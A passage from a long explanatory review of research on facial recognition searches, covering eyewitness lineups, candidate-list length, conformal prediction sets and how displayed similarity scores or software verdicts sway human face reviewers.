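The lineup figures assume perfectly fair lineups, in which an innocent suspect gets a sixth of the picks when the culprit is absent. People recognise faces equally well in both columns. But the police can throw out 287 wrong picks from the lineups, while on the all-suspect lists each of the same mistakes would put an innocent person under suspicion. Detectives might later discover some of those errors from an alibi, but the pick itself would give them no reason to look for one.

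### The look-alike hazard

After a face search, detectives may put the chosen candidate in a photo lineup and show it to an eyewitness. This check is only partly independent of the search. The witness may know nothing about the software, but the software picked the suspect for resembling the culprit, and an honest witness may pick the same person because of that resemblance.

Fitzgerald contrasts this with a fingerprint search. If that leads to the wrong person, there is no particular reason for the person to look like the culprit. A face search tends to find innocent people who look like the culprit, and a composite sketch or a chance encounter in the street can do the same.

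Fillers chosen to match a witness's description give little protection to an innocent suspect found by a face search. Suppose a witness describes a man with red hair and a goatee but doesn't mention his blue eyes or narrow chin. The police find five fillers with red hair and goatees. An innocent suspect identified through a tip would be no more likely than the fillers to have blue eyes and a narrow chin. One found by a face search may well have both. The lineup would look fair to anyone who had only read the description, but the suspect would be the best match to the witness's memory.

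An identification, like an examiner's agreement, is much weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would be a lookalike. If witnesses pick 60% of guilty suspects, about 7% of ordinary innocent suspects and 30% of innocent lookalikes (these figures are also invented), the likelihood ratio of an identification falls from about 9 with ordinary innocent suspects to 2 with lookalikes.

An officer can further raise the risk of a mistaken identification by showing the witness the face-search photograph before the lineup. The National Academies warn that a witness may later find the face familiar and forget that the familiarity came from the photograph. In three Detroit cases that Fitzgerald describes, an identification from photographs followed a mistaken face search. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an international body that sets standards for comparing faces, tells police in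 a draft guideline not to rely on eyewitness identification alone to corroborate a face-search lead.

### A test of lineups for face matching

Fillers could also protect a suspect when an examiner compares photographs. *Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) reports an experiment in which 541 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada each made 28 comparisons between a still from a mock crime video and police-style photographs. They saw a single photograph in half of the comparisons and six in the other half. The culprit was present in half of the comparisons in each format. The students knew that the suspect might be innocent, and they could always answer that nobody matched.

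When the culprit was absent, witnesses wrongly accepted 20% of the single photographs but picked someone from 59% of the lineups. The lineup figure is lower than the 74% expected if they had judged six faces independently, with a 20% chance of wrongly accepting each one.

Yuen did not designate any of the six as the innocent suspect, so the risk to that person has to be estimated. The answer depends on how fair one assumes the lineups to be:

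| Procedure | Culprit picked when present | Innocent suspect picked when absent | Share of suspect picks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single photograph | 83% | 20% | 82% |
| Lineup, if perfectly fair | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| Lineup, if the suspect is one of the plausible faces | 65% | 23% | 74% |
| Lineup, if all six are suspects | 65% | 59% | 54% |

Only a lineup assumed to be perfectly fair beat the single photograph. In practice, the students' picks clustered on a few faces, so a lineup of six had on average only 2.9 plausible members, even though research assistants had chosen fillers who both fit a description of the culprit and generally resembled him or her. A suspect found by a face search would probably be among the plausible faces, so the third row is a better guide than the second to what would happen with fillers like these.

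The last row is the closest to a candidate list, but it overstates the share of correct picks because it leaves out the 22% of culprit-present lineups in which students picked the wrong person. On a real candidate list, those wrong picks would also fall on possible suspects. Including them lowers the share to about 45%.

Fillers also drew picks away from the culprit, reducing correct identifications from 83% to 65%. Answers of "none" were right 84% of the time with single photographs and 78% with lineups. Seeing several faces together did not make the students better at telling the culprit from an innocent suspect, as it should have if it helped them find diagnostic features. The area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) was 0.85 for single photographs and 0.79 for lineups. The lineup figure rose to 0.83 when students also rated how sure they were that each face they had not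 chosen was not the culprit.

Yuen therefore prefers another explanation of how lineups help, called differential filler siphoning. In this theory, fillers draw picks away from the suspect without improving witnesses' judgment, and they should draw more away from innocent suspects than from guilty ones. But even this theory fits the results imperfectly. Compared with single photographs, lineups reduced picks of guilty suspects by 18 percentage points and, assuming the lineups were perfectly fair, picks of innocent suspects by only 10.

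### Where the analogy fails

An eyewitness compares a face with a memory, while a reviewer compares two images on a screen. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* lists this among the differences between eyewitness identification and other forensic comparisons. The reviewer can enlarge the images, check the ears and return to the probe as often as necessary. Unlike a memory, the probe does not fade over time, and another examiner can look at it. Findings about memory, such as the effect of a delay before the lineup, therefore do not directly apply to face reviewers.

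The difference also affects how much fillers can help. In one eyewitness experiment that Yuen cites, witnesses who saw only the suspect wrongly identified 42% of innocent suspects, and a lineup reduced this to 10%. Correct identifications rose slightly, from 62% to 68%. Without fillers, the students comparing photographs made fewer false identifications and more correct ones, so fillers could prevent fewer errors and lose more correct identifications. The contrast may not always be so large, since a meta-analysis of eyewitness studies found a smaller fall in false identifications, from 23% to 10%. The students also had only slightly blurred frontal views of the culprit and no police file to bias them. Real examiners may be more skilled, but they may also have worse images and know incriminating details about the suspect.

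A lineup also needs a suspect, but the first reviewer of a candidate list is still looking for one. Yuen suggests using lineups at the next stage, when a second examiner checks the first one's choice. The second examiner would see the chosen face among fillers without knowing which face the first had picked. If the second examiner picked a filler, the police would know that the comparison had gone wrong, and repeated filler picks could reveal unreliable examiners.

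Suitable fillers would be hard to find, because they would have to resemble the probe as closely as a face that software had selected from millions. One suggestion is to run the probe through a face database from another place and choose fillers who could not have been at the scene. That might make the lineup fair, but it could also make the true match harder to pick out. According to the National Academies, drawing fillers from very large databases makes them more similar to the suspect and leads eyewitnesses to pick fillers more often.

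## Experiments on machine-made face lists and on list length

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares their photograph with those of existing passport holders. An officer then looks through the closest matches to see whether the applicant already holds a passport under another name. White and colleagues modelled their 2015 experiments on this task. Unlike eyewitnesses, the participants did not have to remember a face.

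### The passport experiments

Each probe was a real application photograph. A commercial program made by Cognitec searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to it. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with the applicant's own earlier passport photograph. They shuffled every list so that a face's position did not indicate its score.

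In the first experiment, 36 students reviewed 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. The two photographs of each child were about six years apart, compared with almost ten years for the adults, but faces change much more in childhood.

The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff. Everyone reviewed 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each.

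| Group | Number of people | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers checked about 60 such lists a day in their jobs, yet they did no better than people who had never seen one. Someone who answered "none" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than either group, but would never have caught a fraudster. The reviewers' work therefore had some value, but they evidently picked many wrong faces.

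Years of service did not predict accuracy among the reviewers or the examiners. Individual staff scored from 20% to 85%. One possible reason practice didn't help is that officers may rarely learn whether they were right. White and colleagues cite other studies in which feedback improved face matching, and suggest choosing staff by testing them on lists like these.

The examiners did better mainly because they made fewer wrong picks. Their false-alarm rate was about 25 percentage points lower than the other groups', their misidentification rate was about 20 points lower, and their hit rate was about 18 points higher. But they wrongly answered "none" about as often as the others, so their training or talent seems to have helped them reject lookalikes without making them less likely to overlook a true match. With only seven examiners, these differences are rough estimates. The experiment also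 can't separate the effects of training and selection, since people who are good at comparing faces may be more likely to stay in the job.

None of the participants saw a rank or a score, so deference to the software cannot explain their mistakes. Reviewers who do see ranks and scores might make further errors.

An unexpected result suggests that the size of the database caused some of the errors. Participants were right more often about non-white faces (52.3%) than white ones (48.1%), although people usually find faces of their own ethnicity easier. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more white faces to choose lookalikes from. White and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because they had not designed the experiment to test it.

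The software dates from about 2014, before deep learning transformed face recognition. In a NIST test from that time, it put the true match among the top eight in about 90% of searches of a mugshot database. White and colleagues proposed halving such benchmark scores to estimate how accurate the software and its human users would be together. The rule is very rough because the benchmark score counts only searches for people who are in the database, while half of the lists in the experiment had no true match. The rule also assumes that reviewers would do equally well with lists from better software.

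### Examiners and super-recognisers

Other research on professionals is similarly mixed. *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* reviews 29 published tests that compared professionals with novices, and 12 of them found no significant difference. Some of those tests may have been too small to detect one, but a job title is still a poor guide to skill.

Seven super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, later took the passport test. They got 76% of the lists right, which was not significantly different from the examiners' 69%.

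Super-recognisers are accurate after seeing a pair of faces for only two seconds. Examiners compare the faces feature by feature, and they outperform students only when they have more time. In a 2018 proficiency test of 20 pairs, set by the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, the examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on average and the super-recognisers 1.1 hours. Their accuracy was about the same, but nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident statements that two different people were the same person, while the examiners made no such errors.

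This matters for a candidate list because a confident wrong pick is likely to impress a detective. Super-recognisers may be well suited to searching a list quickly for a possible match, if somebody more cautious checks what they find. Many organisations use neither group and give the task to staff with no formal training in comparing faces.

### Why better software can make the reviewer's task harder

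Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared candidate lists made by older and newer algorithms. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more accurate algorithms put more confusable faces on the lists, which reduced both correct identifications when the target was on the list and correct rejections when the target was absent.

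An older program might give two strangers a high score because the lighting or head angle is similar, and a reviewer can see at once that the faces differ. A newer program is less sensitive to lighting and angle, so the strangers it lists are more likely to have faces like the one in the probe photo.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) studied a related effect with single pairs of faces. The researchers used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and looked for pairs of different people that each algorithm wrongly matched at various thresholds. A threshold's false match rate is the share of all different-person pairs that the software accepts at that threshold. The researchers then showed the wrongly matched pairs and some true matches to 801 untrained people, who saw no scores or decisions from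 the software.

| False match rate at which the software accepts the pair | Wrong pairs that people accepted |
|---|---|
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% |

People accepted 67% of the true matches, so they were about 8 times as likely to accept a true match as a wrong pair from the first group, but only about 3 times as likely to accept a true match as a wrong pair from the last group. Nine of the 12 pairs that each participant saw showed different people, which may have made participants more inclined to answer "different" than they would be in another setting.

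The algorithms also differed in how often people accepted their wrong pairs. At the strictest setting, the rate was roughly 17% for two of them and about 29% for a third. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many errors it makes. That seems sensible, but each algorithm supplied only three wrong pairs at this setting, so one pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference. Ranking the algorithms with any confidence would require a larger set of faces.

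Human and machine judgments of resemblance sometimes differ. The 2018 proficiency test also included ten openly available neural networks. Among the seven pairs that showed different people, those that the networks scored as more similar tended to look less similar to the human participants. This suggests that a reviewer may notice differences that some programs miss, but seven pairs is a small sample, and Edakoth and colleagues found the opposite with commercial software and high-quality photographs.

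Stricter software can leave fewer errors after review, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors it makes. Suppose a system makes a million comparisons between different people. With a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces 1,000 wrong matches, and at the rates in the table reviewers would accept about 90 of them. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers would accept about two.

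A list without a threshold doesn't have this advantage, because it always contains the same number of faces. Better software can still help by putting the true match on more of the lists. Suppose that the old program lists the true match for 80% of people who are in the gallery, and the new one for 98%. Because the new program's lookalikes are closer, the reviewer's hit rate on target-present lists falls from 60% to 56%, misidentifications rise from 20% to 22%, and false alarms on target-absent lists rise from 40% to 45%. These invented rates give the following results for 1,000 searches:

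| People sought who are in the gallery | Right picks, old program | Right picks, new program | Wrong picks, old program | Wrong picks, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 240 | 274 | 320 | 337 |
| 50 | 24 | 27 | 392 | 439 |

The reviewer does worse with the new program on both kinds of list. When half of the people sought are in the gallery, the program and reviewer together still make 34 more right picks, along with 17 more wrong ones. When only one in 20 is there, they make three more right picks and 47 more wrong ones. An upgrade could therefore help one office and harm another, and neither could tell which to expect from a benchmark of the software alone.

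### Larger databases

Argueta and colleagues directly tested the effect of database size, though their participants worked from memory rather than comparing faces side by side. At the University of Notre Dame, 104 participants sorted photographs until they could tell a "culprit" from four other people. A minute later they saw a lineup of six faces, one at a time. For lineups without the culprit, the researchers used software to find the stranger most like the culprit in a gallery of police photographs, and put that person among five fillers.

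Participants picked the software's lookalike in 8% of the lineups when the gallery held 500 images, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held 24,000. The share of lineups that they correctly rejected fell from about 60% with the smallest gallery to 37.5% with the largest. They picked the real culprit in about 54% of culprit-present lineups, so they were between 6 and 7 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one with the smallest gallery, and less than 3 times as likely with the largest.

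The experiment used only eight culprits, all African American men. The researchers tested the largest gallery in a separate phase, after replacing two of the original six culprits, so some of the increase may be due to the particular faces. Picks of fillers also rose, from 32% to 42%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that the larger gallery made people more confident in their mistakes. Average confidence was 5.8 out of 10 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest, and the difference between the smallest and largest could easily be chance.

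Michigan's gallery of 49 million images was about 2,000 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, which had 24,000. The results are not enough to calculate how often a reviewer or witness would accept a lookalike from a gallery the size of Michigan's, but there is no obvious reason for lookalikes to stop getting closer at 24,000 images.

### Low-resolution probes

The passport photographs and those used by Edakoth and colleagues were clear. Merino and colleagues tested probes with very few pixels. They showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of police photographs, after shrinking one photograph in each pair. Half of the pairs showed the same person. The researchers chose difficult pairs, in which software had scored different people as similar or photographs of the same person as dissimilar.

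| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | People's average certainty | Software correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Certainty here is an average in which a definite answer counts as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. It barely fell between 30 and 10 pixels, while accuracy dropped to chance. People were therefore poor judges of when an image was too small to use. (The 35.9% at five pixels is below chance presumably because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer.)

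The software, a widely used research algorithm called ArcFace, did far better than people until the probe had only five pixels between the pupils. At that resolution, it wrongly matched about two-thirds of the pairs that showed different people. People did slightly better, but neither was useful.

Between 10 and 30 pixels, untrained reviewers who overruled the software on these pairs would usually have made the result worse. The images had lost detail but still showed well-lit faces from the front. Surveillance stills often combine low resolution with shadow, blur and an awkward angle, which may affect people and software differently. Trained examiners might do better, or at least know when not to give an opinion.

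### Longer lists

By elementary probability, longer lists should produce more false alarms, and Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) found that they did in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*. The researchers tested inexperienced reviewers in one experiment and experienced ones in another. The experienced reviewers were face examiners employed by the Australian government, and they reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces.

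In both groups, lists of 100 led to more false alarms, fewer hits, lower confidence and slower answers. The fall in hits weakens the main argument for long lists, which is that they are more likely to include the true match. A reviewer may tire before reaching the right face, or settle for another one first.

In the earlier example, extending the list from eight candidates to 100 added 30 hits, but only because the reviewer's hit rate stayed at 60%. If the longer list lowers that rate to 53%, it adds no hits but still produces the extra false alarms.

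Heyer and colleagues also found that accurate answers tended to come quickly. When reviewers did not find the face early, they seem to have guessed, which produced many errors. Easy lists are likely to be both quicker to review and more often answered correctly, so hurrying reviewers would not necessarily make them more accurate. In Merino and colleagues' experiment with single pairs, the most accurate answers took six to nine seconds, longer than the average. Still, a pick that comes only after a long search through a list should probably get an extra check.

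These findings favour short lists, at least when the software usually ranks the true match near the top. Detroit's lists had 243 faces each, more than twice as many as the longest list Heyer and colleagues tested. The analyst in the Robert Williams case chose the face ranked ninth. A list of eight would have left Williams out, although the analyst might then have picked somebody else.

Short lists have a drawback too, because the true match may rank below the cutoff when the probe image is poor. A better design would show a short list when the software can separate one candidate from the rest and a longer one when it cannot.

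### Lists that vary in length

A prediction set is a list of this sort, and its length varies from case to case. The usual method, conformal prediction, sets a rule for including answers so that the list contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic version for software that labels pictures.

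The developers collect pictures that have known correct labels and were not used to train the software. They score each picture by subtracting the probability the software gave the correct label from 1, so a high score means the software did badly. With *n* pictures and a permitted error rate of *α*, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new picture, the software scores each possible label in the same way and lists those that score below the cut-off.

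Suppose there are 999 test pictures and the permitted error rate is 10%. The cut-off is then the 900th lowest result. If that is 0.85, the list includes every label the software gives a probability above 15%. A picture that gets 97% for "kettle" produces a list of one, while a picture that gets 40% for "jug", 30% for "vase" and 20% for "kettle" produces a list of three.

The method works even if the software's probabilities are badly wrong. It requires only that the new pictures come from the same kind of source as the test pictures. The result for a new picture's correct label is then equally likely to take any position when ranked with the 999 earlier results, so it has a 90% chance of falling below the 900th.

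Cresswell and colleagues compared these variable-length lists with lists that always had three labels. Their participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, one group had no help, another saw the fixed lists, and a third saw the variable ones. The researchers set the variable lists to contain the right answer about as often as the fixed lists did.

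| Task | Software's first answer correct | Fixed list of three contains the answer | Variable list contains the answer | Average length of variable list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the variable lists than with the fixed ones, although the variable lists contained the right answer slightly less often. The participants did not see the software's ranking or probabilities, but they knew how often the lists contained the right answer.

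Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people treated a long list as a sign that the software was unsure. But the variable-length lists were also shorter on average, so people may simply have had fewer wrong answers to consider. A comparison with fixed lists of one or two labels would help to separate these explanations, though such lists would contain the right answer less often.

### Choosing only from the list

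The participants in that experiment could choose an answer that was not on the list. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) compared allowing this with requiring people to choose from the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) reports that people labelling images were more accurate when they had to choose from the list.

The rule helps if people wrongly reject lists that contain the right answer more often than they find the right answer when the list lacks it. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 lists contain the right answer. With a free choice, people wrongly reject 60 of those lists, and they find the right answer for 30 of the 100 pictures whose lists lack it. If the rule leads them to the right answer in 45 of the 60 cases, it gains 45 correct answers and loses 30. But nobody who follows the rule can get more than 900 right.

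This result does not carry over to face searches, because many of them have no true match, whereas every picture in a labelling task has a correct label. Forcing reviewers to choose a candidate would produce a false alarm on every list without the target, so they must always be able to answer "none".

The effect of list length also depends on the person choosing. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. Suppose extending a list from two answers to ten raises the chance that it contains the right one from 80% to 95%. The expert's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, while the guesser's falls from 40% to 9.5%. Real reviewers are somewhere between the two. The experienced examiners in Heyer and colleagues' study were evidently too far from the simulated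 expert to benefit from a list of 100 faces.

### When the cases are unfamiliar

The promised probability can fail when new cases differ from those the developers used to set the cut-off. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested people on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images. Longer lists went with lower accuracy on the familiar kinds but not on the unfamiliar ones. When the unfamiliar images were also hard and the software made more errors, people who relied on their own judgment and a label search tool may have been more likely to find the right answer.

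Long lists still helped somewhat with the hard, unfamiliar images. With lists of about 91 labels, people chose answers that were on average 3.4 steps from the correct one in a hierarchy of categories, compared with 4.2 steps with lists of about 30. They may have used the list for clues. Closer answers are useful if a near miss has some value, as when somebody labels a picture with the wrong breed of dog, but in a face search a near miss is an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

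*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that prediction sets have not yet had much practical impact despite progress on the method, arguably because organisations want to control the consequences of a decision, and a list of possible answers is only a step towards making one.

For a face search, a prediction set would be a list of everyone who scores above a threshold chosen to keep, say, 90% of true matches. With clear photographs, most lists might hold one face or none, so the reviewer would see fewer lookalikes. But the 90% would apply only to people who are in the gallery, and only as an average across searches. If four-fifths of the probe photographs were clear, the lists could contain the true match for 99% of the clear ones and only 54% of the blurred ones, and still meet the 90% target. A police force would need to set separate thresholds for poor images, using searches with similarly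 poor images for which it already knew the right answer.

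## Experiments that change the rank or score the reviewer sees

White and colleagues hid the scores and shuffled the faces in their passport experiment, so deference to the software could not explain the mistakes. To measure deference, researchers keep the images the same and change only the rank, score or verdict shown with them. Any difference in people's judgments must then come from the display.

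Most of these experiments assign the ranks or scores at random. This isolates the effect of showing reviewers a rank or score, but random values carry no information about the images. The experiments can therefore show that people follow a machine's output, but not whether they would do better without the output of a real system.

### Moving the true match in fingerprint lists

In the largest experiment, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 candidate lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 prints, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. In ordinary searches the true match usually comes first, so examiners have good reason to expect it there. The researchers moved it between four positions, ranging from first to last, and left it off some lists.

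The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive, especially when they compared the prints quickly. The true match's score had no effect. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications at the top of the list, even when the true match was further down.

The errors on true matches are the clearest evidence that rank matters, because moving a print does not change its ridges. The false identifications are harder to interpret. If the other prints kept their original order, the closest non-matches were near the top, and examiners may have picked them because they looked similar. However, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes the order in the study Dror and colleagues published in 2012 as random, which would make position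 the likely cause. It also reports that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first.

### Random scores on three innocent faces

Stewart and Kukucka ran a similar experiment with faces. They told 149 American adults, recruited online, that the study compared two facial recognition programs. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance picture of a real suspect with photos of three similar-looking, presumably innocent people, which the researchers had found through an image search. Participants rated each face's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked one or answered "none".

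The researchers randomly paired each face with a score of 98, 90 or 84 in one task and with a piece of biographical information in the other.

| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
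| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they picked. Of the 110 people who picked someone in the score task, 38 chose the face scored 98, 35 chose the face scored 90, and 37 chose the face scored 84. A test with so few people could have missed a moderate effect. The true share of people who would choose the top-scored face could plausibly be between about 26% and 43%.

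The order of the faces may also explain some of the decline in the ratings, since the face with 98 always came first, followed by 90 and then 84.

In the score task, 74% of participants picked an innocent person, compared with 57% in the biography task. The scores may have contributed, because a list with scores of 98, 90 and 84 out of 100 suggests that the culprit is on it, which could raise picks of all three faces equally. But the two tasks used different faces, and no group saw the score task's faces without scores, so the experiment can't show whether the scores contributed to the difference.

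In the biography task, participants picked the face paired with a criminal record half the time, although a criminal record has nothing to do with what a face looks like. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that a story may influence people more than a number. They also note that the faces in the score task were all white and those in the biography task all Black, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and bias tends to have more effect on hard judgments. The experiment can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of race.

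Participants picked a man who was in prison at the time of the crime no less often than the military veteran, although being in prison should have ruled him out. Some may have noticed that he had been in prison but not when. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a check with six statements about what they had seen. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest but kept them. Inattention normally weakens an effect, so it probably doesn't account for the influence of the criminal record, but it does make it less reassuring that scores had no effect on picks.

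Each task used only one suspect, so the results may depend on the particular faces. Neither list contained the true match, so the results cannot show whether an accurate score would have helped people find it. The lookalikes were also not very close, and only one had an average similarity rating above the middle of the scale. Stewart and Kukucka expect a stronger effect in real searches, which return closer lookalikes and much longer lists.

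### Told "same" or told "different"

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested verdicts on single pairs of faces. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, after excluding those who misjudged pairs of celebrities. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs on paper. Some saw the pairs alone. Others saw each pair with a label, either "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and were told that it came from a computer or from another person. Two versions of the booklet gave each pair opposite labels.

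| Label beside the pair | Accepted as a match when it was one | Accepted as a match when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels made people more or less willing to say "match", but had no clear effect on their ability to tell matches from non-matches. This counts against Fysh and Bindemann's earlier suggestion that labels distract people from the faces, since distraction should reduce that ability.

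Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step on their seven-point scale, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match. That description holds for the middle of the scale, but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a point. People without labels already accepted 19% of the mismatched pairs, so about three-quarters of the wrong acceptances under a "same person" label would probably have happened without the label.

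The supposed source of the label made almost no difference. Volunteers wrongly judged two faces to be the same person 8.7 percentage points more often when a computer had supposedly labeled them "same person" rather than "different people", and 8.3 points more often when a human had. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify faces said they distrusted it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. A second examiner who knows the first examiner's conclusion may therefore be just as biased as one who knows the software's.

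An algorithm's decision seems to influence people more when the faces are harder to see. In a follow-up, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people judged unmasked pairs with 79% to 81% accuracy, whatever the algorithm's supposed decision. With masks, their accuracy fell to between 63% and 70%, and the algorithm's decision swayed them more. Blurred surveillance pictures may well have the same effect, though the experiment did not test them.

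### Should a reviewer use a valid score?

The labels in Howard's experiment were wrong half the time. A real system is usually much more accurate, so a reviewer who doesn't look at its output misses useful information.

Suppose a machine gives a verdict on 1,000 pairs, half of them true matches, and is right about 90% of each kind. Suppose also that people respond to its verdicts as Howard's volunteers did to the labels. Without seeing the verdicts, they would get about 755 pairs right, and with them about 768. They would wrongly disagree with 18 fewer of its 900 right verdicts, but they would also catch five fewer of its 100 errors. Showing the verdict therefore makes the reviewer's answers slightly more accurate and the reviewer a slightly worse check on the machine. (The machine alone would get 900 right.)

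This example assumes that the machine's errors are no harder to spot than other wrong pairs. But in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, people who saw no machine output accepted the highest-scoring false matches more than twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Displayed scores would therefore be highest for the false matches that people are already most likely to accept, and would encourage more of these mistakes.

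But people's similarity judgments only partly match the software's. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) had 111 people rate the similarity of 160 pairs of faces and compared the ratings with a research system's scores. The correlation was 0.54 for true matches and 0.43 for mismatches, though there were only 16 mismatches. A score can therefore give a reviewer new information, but it partly repeats what the reviewer has already noticed.

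Stewart and Kukucka reject the argument that outside information is harmless if it makes examiners more accurate. They were writing about irrelevant details such as a criminal record. An examiner who relies on one may reach the right answer, but others will assume the answer came from expertise in comparing faces and may then give it too much weight or count the same evidence twice.

A similarity score, unlike a criminal record, is about the faces, but it can still be counted twice. If a high score helps convince an examiner, a detective who then adds the score to the examiner's opinion is using it twice. The best display therefore depends on the reviewer's role. Someone who makes the final decision has good reason to use a valid score, while someone providing an independent check should reach a conclusion before seeing it. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process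 in the forensic fingerprint environment*, discuss removing scores and shuffling the list in Dutch police work, but say that this needs more research.

### Experiments with real scores

Three recent studies used real scores instead of random ones. In Mueller and colleagues' main experiments, Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, 10% of them mismatches. They rated each pair first without help and then with the system's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

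People who saw only verdicts and people who saw scores improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only verdicts were more inclined to say "match", and a verdict changed their confidence just as much when the system's score was borderline as when it was decisive. People who saw scores changed their confidence less in borderline cases. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing scores instead of bare verdicts.

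This is good evidence that people can understand a score, but not that a score helps them catch errors, since the system was right about all 160 pairs. The researchers also tested the two versions in consecutive experiments, so other differences between the groups could have affected the results.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, included cases where the system was wrong. They showed 75 people in Germany 160 pairs, all with the system's verdict and half also with a similarity percentage. The percentage made people more certain of their answers and raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but it helped only when the verdict was right. People were about 29 points less accurate when the verdict was wrong, and the percentage did not reduce this gap.

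Most of the wrong verdicts had scores close to the cut-off, so people could have used the percentages to identify doubtful verdicts, but they didn't. The scale may be part of the reason. The software called a pair a match if its similarity was at least 60%, so a pair at 55% appeared as a "mismatch" even though 55% sounds more like a match. Mueller and colleagues had rescaled their scores to put the cut-off at 0.5, explained this to participants, and shown the score without a verdict. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score beside a verdict increases confidence in the verdict, while a score alone prompts people to evaluate the faces. However, the experiment included only 12 wrong verdicts, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

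Of the three studies, only the third used long candidate lists. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the display of SARI, the Italian police system, which returns 50 faces with a similarity percentage for each. The 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds, then looked for it in ten lists, half of which contained it. They could also bring back the original face to compare it side by side with the candidates. One group saw no percentages, another saw them, and a third saw them with an instruction to ignore them, as Italian officers are sometimes told to do.

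| Display | True match picked when present | Someone picked when absent |
|---|---|---|
| No percentages | 61% | 31% |
| Percentages | 54% | 38% |
| Percentages, with instruction to ignore them | 58% | 40% |

These figures average the results for three screen layouts. People did slightly worse with percentages. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only 60 people in each group, there could still be a real effect. When the faces appeared one at a time, false alarms rose from 24% without percentages to 44% with them, and to 52% when people were told to ignore them. This difference between layouts narrowly missed significance, so it needs a larger test. If all groups saw the faces in the software's order, those without percentages could also have guessed which ones it rated highest.

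Telling people to ignore the percentages evidently did not make them more accurate. Kokje and colleagues describe a similar result from Fysh and Bindemann's 2018 experiment on pairs. People were more accurate when the machine's verdict was right, even if the researchers had told them to disregard it. After a round in which the machine was always right and they received feedback, people relied on it more and made more errors when it was wrong.

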